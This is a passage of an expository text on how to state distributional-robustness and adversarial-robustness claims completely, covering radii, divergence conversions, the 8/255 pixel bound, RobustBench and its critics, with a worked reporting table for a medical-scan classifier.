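A developer can always pick some radius, with or without a reason, and claim that the model is robust to distribution shift. The claim means that if the target distribution lies within a distance r of the nominal distribution, measured by D, then the expected loss is at most B. For the classifier with 5% errors, one such claim is that the error rate is at most 10% if the target lies within a chi-square distance of 0.0526.

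No deployment can refute this conditional, because it follows arithmetically from the 5% error rate. If the error rate at the next hospital is 15%, that hospital must lie at a distance of at least 0.21, which is outside the ball, so the conditional remains true. It limits the error rate at a new hospital only if that hospital lies inside the ball. A developer who picked r arbitrarily has given no reason to believe that it does, so the claim describes how sensitive the model is to distribution shift, not how it will perform.

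### When part of the claim is missing

Security researchers had the same problem with adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker designs to make a model fail. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue that unless a paper states what the attacker can do, its claims are often either impossible to falsify or trivially false. How a claim about distribution shift loses its meaning depends on which part is missing.

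- **Radius:** Without r, "robust" could refer to every shift or only to some. No classifier that makes mistakes is robust to every shift, because the target could consist entirely of those mistakes. Every classifier is robust to some shift, because a small enough one barely changes its error rate.
- **Distance:** At a radius of 0.0526, the worst error is 10% for the chi-square divergence, 10.3% for total variation, 12.1% for the halved chi-square divergence and 13.5% for KL. For the Wasserstein distance, the error rate alone does not determine it.
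- **Bound:** Every classifier satisfies the conditional at every radius if B can be 100%.
- **Nominal distribution:** Suppose the classifier makes 1% errors on its training data and 5% on held-out data. At a radius of 0.0526, the worst error is 3.3% around the training data and 10% around the held-out data.

### Converting one distance into another

A reader who knows the radius in one distance might hope to convert it. For the move from 5% to 10% errors, the chi-square divergence is 0.0526, the KL divergence is 0.0207 nats and the total variation distance is 0.05. Three inequalities relate these distances for any two distributions:

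- KL ≤ ln(1 + chi-square). The average ratio under the shifted distribution is 1 + chi-square, and by Jensen's inequality the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average.
- Total variation ≤ ½ · √(chi-square). Total variation is half the average size of (ratio − 1), and an average size is at most the root mean square.
- Total variation ≤ √(KL/2), which is Pinsker's inequality.

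Converting a radius from one distance to another with these inequalities loosens the certificate. For example, suppose the target distribution lies within a chi-square distance of 0.0526, but a colleague's software supports only other distances.

| Distance used for the certificate | Limit implied by chi-square ≤ 0.0526 | Certificate for the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 0.0526 | 10% |
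| KL | 0.0513 | 13.3% |
| Total variation | 0.115 | 16.5% |

A bound on the KL divergence or the total variation distance does not imply a bound on the chi-square divergence. For example, if the frequency of one type of scan rises from one in a million to one in a thousand, the KL divergence is only 0.006 nats and the total variation distance 0.001, but the chi-square divergence is about 1.

At small radii, a KL radius is roughly equivalent to a chi-square radius twice as large. A KL radius of 0.01 gives the classifier a worst-case error of 8.4%, and a chi-square radius of 0.02 gives 8.1%. At larger radii the two diverge, with a KL radius of 1 giving 56% and a chi-square radius of 2 giving 36%. In *Understanding Distributional Ambiguity via Non-robust Chance Constraint*, Ma, Leung and colleagues (2020) tested the approximation behind this equivalence on portfolios. It was within about 0.1%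 of the exact worst case at a KL radius of 0.01. For heavy-tailed returns and a divergence suited to them, it was off by 57% at a radius of 0.78.

Any conversion between an f-divergence radius and a Wasserstein radius depends on the data. Long and colleagues show this for prediction sets. Raising the quantile level from 95% to 96% moves the threshold past 100 of 10,000 validation scores, while a Wasserstein radius adds a fixed amount to the threshold. Raising the level hardly moves the threshold if those 100 scores lie close together, but may move it much further than necessary if they are spread out.

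### A radius as the chance of a large loss

Ma and colleagues try to translate the radius into terms that a business manager would recognize. In their example, a KL radius of 0.01 has the same effect as requiring that a portfolio's return fall below −13% at most 2% of the time. The second condition is an ordinary chance constraint, which limits the probability of a bad outcome under a single distribution. They find the match as follows:

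1. Solve the DRO problem at radius r and record its optimal value, the best worst-case expected return.
2. Solve a second problem that maximizes the expected return under the nominal distribution, subject to a limit on the chance of a large loss.
3. Adjust the size and probability of that loss until the two optimal values are equal.

The translation is attractive because an investor can say how often she would tolerate a 13% loss. But it matches only the optimal values, so the two problems' optimal portfolios may differ. A single radius also matches many pairs of loss and probability. When the portfolio weights are unbounded, the chance-constrained problem always has the higher optimal value. Ma and colleagues count this as better performance, but they are comparing an ordinary expected return with a worst-case one.

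The matching radius also depends heavily on the assumed nominal distribution. For a 2% chance of a large daily loss on US Treasuries, it was 0.000002 with a heavy-tailed distribution fitted to past returns and about 0.00000000000003 with a normal one. For shares under the normal distribution, the radius was 0.00012 whether the investor tolerated the loss 2% or 5% of the time, although her tolerance was supposed to determine the radius.

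A more basic problem is that the 2% is a probability under the nominal distribution, so it is correct only if the data do not shift. It is plainer to state how far the certificate lies from the ordinary expected value. At a KL radius of 0.01, the certificate is about 0.14 standard deviations worse for any portfolio.

### Whether every regularized model is robust

A sceptic can object that the label "distributionally robust" is uninformative. The square-root LASSO is the same as Wasserstein DRO with the penalty weight as its radius, so anyone who has fitted one has trained a distributionally robust model. Even ERM can qualify, because in Li and colleagues' example, DRO returned the ERM decision at every radius below 1.

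The objection is correct about the label "robust", since every model is robust at some radius, but it does not apply to a claim that states both a radius and an error bound. Take the two regression models from earlier, whose worst root mean squared errors are 10 + 5r and 10.5 + r. If their features are standardized and move by one standard deviation (r = 1), the worst errors are 15 and 11.5. The claim that the error stays below 12 at that radius is therefore false of the first model and true of the second, although both could be the output of a LASSO with some penalty.

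Stating the radius also shows how little protection a typical penalty implies. With a penalty of 0.062, the adversary can move every standardized feature by about 0.062 standard deviations. If patients' ages have a standard deviation of 15 years, this is an error of about 11 months in recorded age.

### A fixed radius as a yardstick

An arbitrary radius can still be useful if everyone uses the same one. Researchers who study adversarial images have shared a bound of 8/255 for years. Each pixel has brightness values from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each value by at most 8, or about 3% of the range. In DRO terms, the ambiguity set contains every distribution reachable by altering each image within this bound and keeping its label. A Wasserstein ball usually limits the average change instead.

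Before there was a standard test, researchers often overstated their results. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, count 18 proposed defences that proved less robust in later tests than first reported. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, set up a leaderboard with a fixed bound (8/255 for CIFAR-10's small images and 4/255 for ImageNet's larger ones) and a fixed sequence of four attacks. The leaderboard reports robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly after the attacks. It excludes some designs, such as randomized classifiers, that can make standard attacks fail without making the model more robust.

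The leaderboard made more than 120 evaluations comparable. The best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 66.56% in an early version and 75.28% among the 98 models that Bunzel (2026) analysed in *VanillaBench*. These figures show that the models improved slowly, whether or not 8/255 is the right radius.

Robust accuracies are comparable only when they are measured at the same bound. In *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025), one training method's robust accuracy fell from 47% at 8/255 to 33% at 12/255, 22% at 16/255 and 11% at 32/255. If a paper reported "47% robust accuracy" without the bound, readers couldn't tell whether the result was weak or strong.

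### What the pixel bound leaves out

Croce and colleagues took the bound from earlier work, on the grounds that an image's true label should not change within it. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) points out that this reasoning would also support other values, and finds no rigorous justification for the usual one. It also notes that the ranking of two models by robust accuracy can reverse when the bound changes, and that robustness under one measure of pixel distance does not carry over to others.

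An image altered within the chosen radius may no longer fit its original label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) examined the 2,629 altered images that their best model got wrong. They judged 727 invalid because the attack had made the object unrecognizable or turned it into something else. They estimate that people would classify only about 90% of the altered test images correctly, so a model with human-level robustness would still not score 100%. The estimate is rough because the three people who judged the images all belonged to the research team.

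Gilmer and colleagues object that the bound has little to do with real attacks. They could not find a real system whose attackers needed to make unnoticeable changes. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Pixel distance is also a poor measure of what people see, since shifting a photograph by one pixel is nearly invisible but usually counts as a large change.

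A model for recognizing handwritten digits that nobody had yet broken within its own bound failed outside it. Changing only background pixels reduced its accuracy to 0%. Drawing random lines across the image was also effective, and half the time it caused an error within six attempts.

In their simplest attack, the attacker submits unaltered images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they raise the error rate on such images. Bunzel's figures show that this problem persists. The most robust CIFAR-10 model has an error rate of 6.4% on unaltered images, compared with 0.5% for the best ordinary model. Part of the gap comes from architecture, but robust models are still 7.6 percentage points less accurate on average than ordinary models of the same or a similar architecture. Robust accuracy alone is therefore not enough to determine whether a defended model is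 the better choice. In a comparison that Gilmer and colleagues reproduce, it is better than an undefended one only if attackers are present at least 7.1% of the time.

Other critics consider the bound too generous to the attacker. According to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), the standard attacks at 8/255 alter images so strongly that even simple detectors find nearly all of the changes.

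Carlini and colleagues accept that pixel bounds are highly limited but defend them as a minimum test, because a model that fails under tiny changes will almost certainly fail under realistic attacks, which are less restricted. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that clear, quantifiable rules made follow-up research easier. But they observe that the best methods for the pixel problem amount to optimizing the benchmark directly, and that those methods' gains have not carried over to other kinds of attack.

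### A yardstick for distribution shift

The argument for a minimum test is weaker for distribution balls, because realistic shifts are often narrower than the ball. The classifier's error rate can reach 10% within a chi-square ball of radius 0.0526, but only 5.7% if the whole shift comes from a change in patients' ages. Failing the test therefore does not imply that the classifier would fail at a real hospital.

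A fixed chi-square radius would also be useless for ranking classifiers by error rate, since it gives the same order as ordinary accuracy. The pixel bound is informative because robust accuracy has to be measured separately from ordinary accuracy, and a standard test for distribution shift needs the same property. For example, the test could fix a chi-square radius of 1 and let only the share of old patients change. The classifier with 5% errors would then have a worst error of 8%, while a classifier with 6% errors in both age groups would stay at 6%. Other fields may need other tests. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses a pixel bound of 4/255 and repeats the comparison at 8/255 to see how much the choice of bound matters.

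### A complete claim

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) gives a good example of an adversarial robustness claim. The claim includes the accuracy (90%), the distance measure (the largest change to any pixel value), the bound on that distance (0.031, or 8/255) and the attacker's full access to the model. A claim about distribution shift also needs the nominal distribution and the reason for choosing the radius. For the classifier in the running example, a developer could report the following.

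| Part of the claim | What to report |
|---|---|
| Nominal distribution | Last year's scans at one hospital, estimated from 10,000 labelled scans not used in training |
| Error rate there | 5% (95% interval from 4.57% to 5.43%) |
| Distance | Chi-square divergence of the target from the nominal distribution, not halved |
| Radius | 0.1 |
| Reason for the radius | Convention. The re-collected CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test sets were at least this far from the originals |
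| Bound | 12.6% errors, with 97.5% confidence, starting from the upper end of the interval |
| Breaking point for 10% errors | 0.0526 (from 0.041 to 0.068 with sampling error) |
| One plausible shift | 7% errors if 30% of patients are old and nothing else changes |
| Check at the next hospital | Label about 160 scans, enough to distinguish 10% errors from 5% nine times out of ten |

The developer could write to the next hospital, "The error rate will be at most 12.6% if your scans are within a chi-square distance of 0.1 of ours. We chose 0.1 by convention and have not measured how far your scans are from ours."
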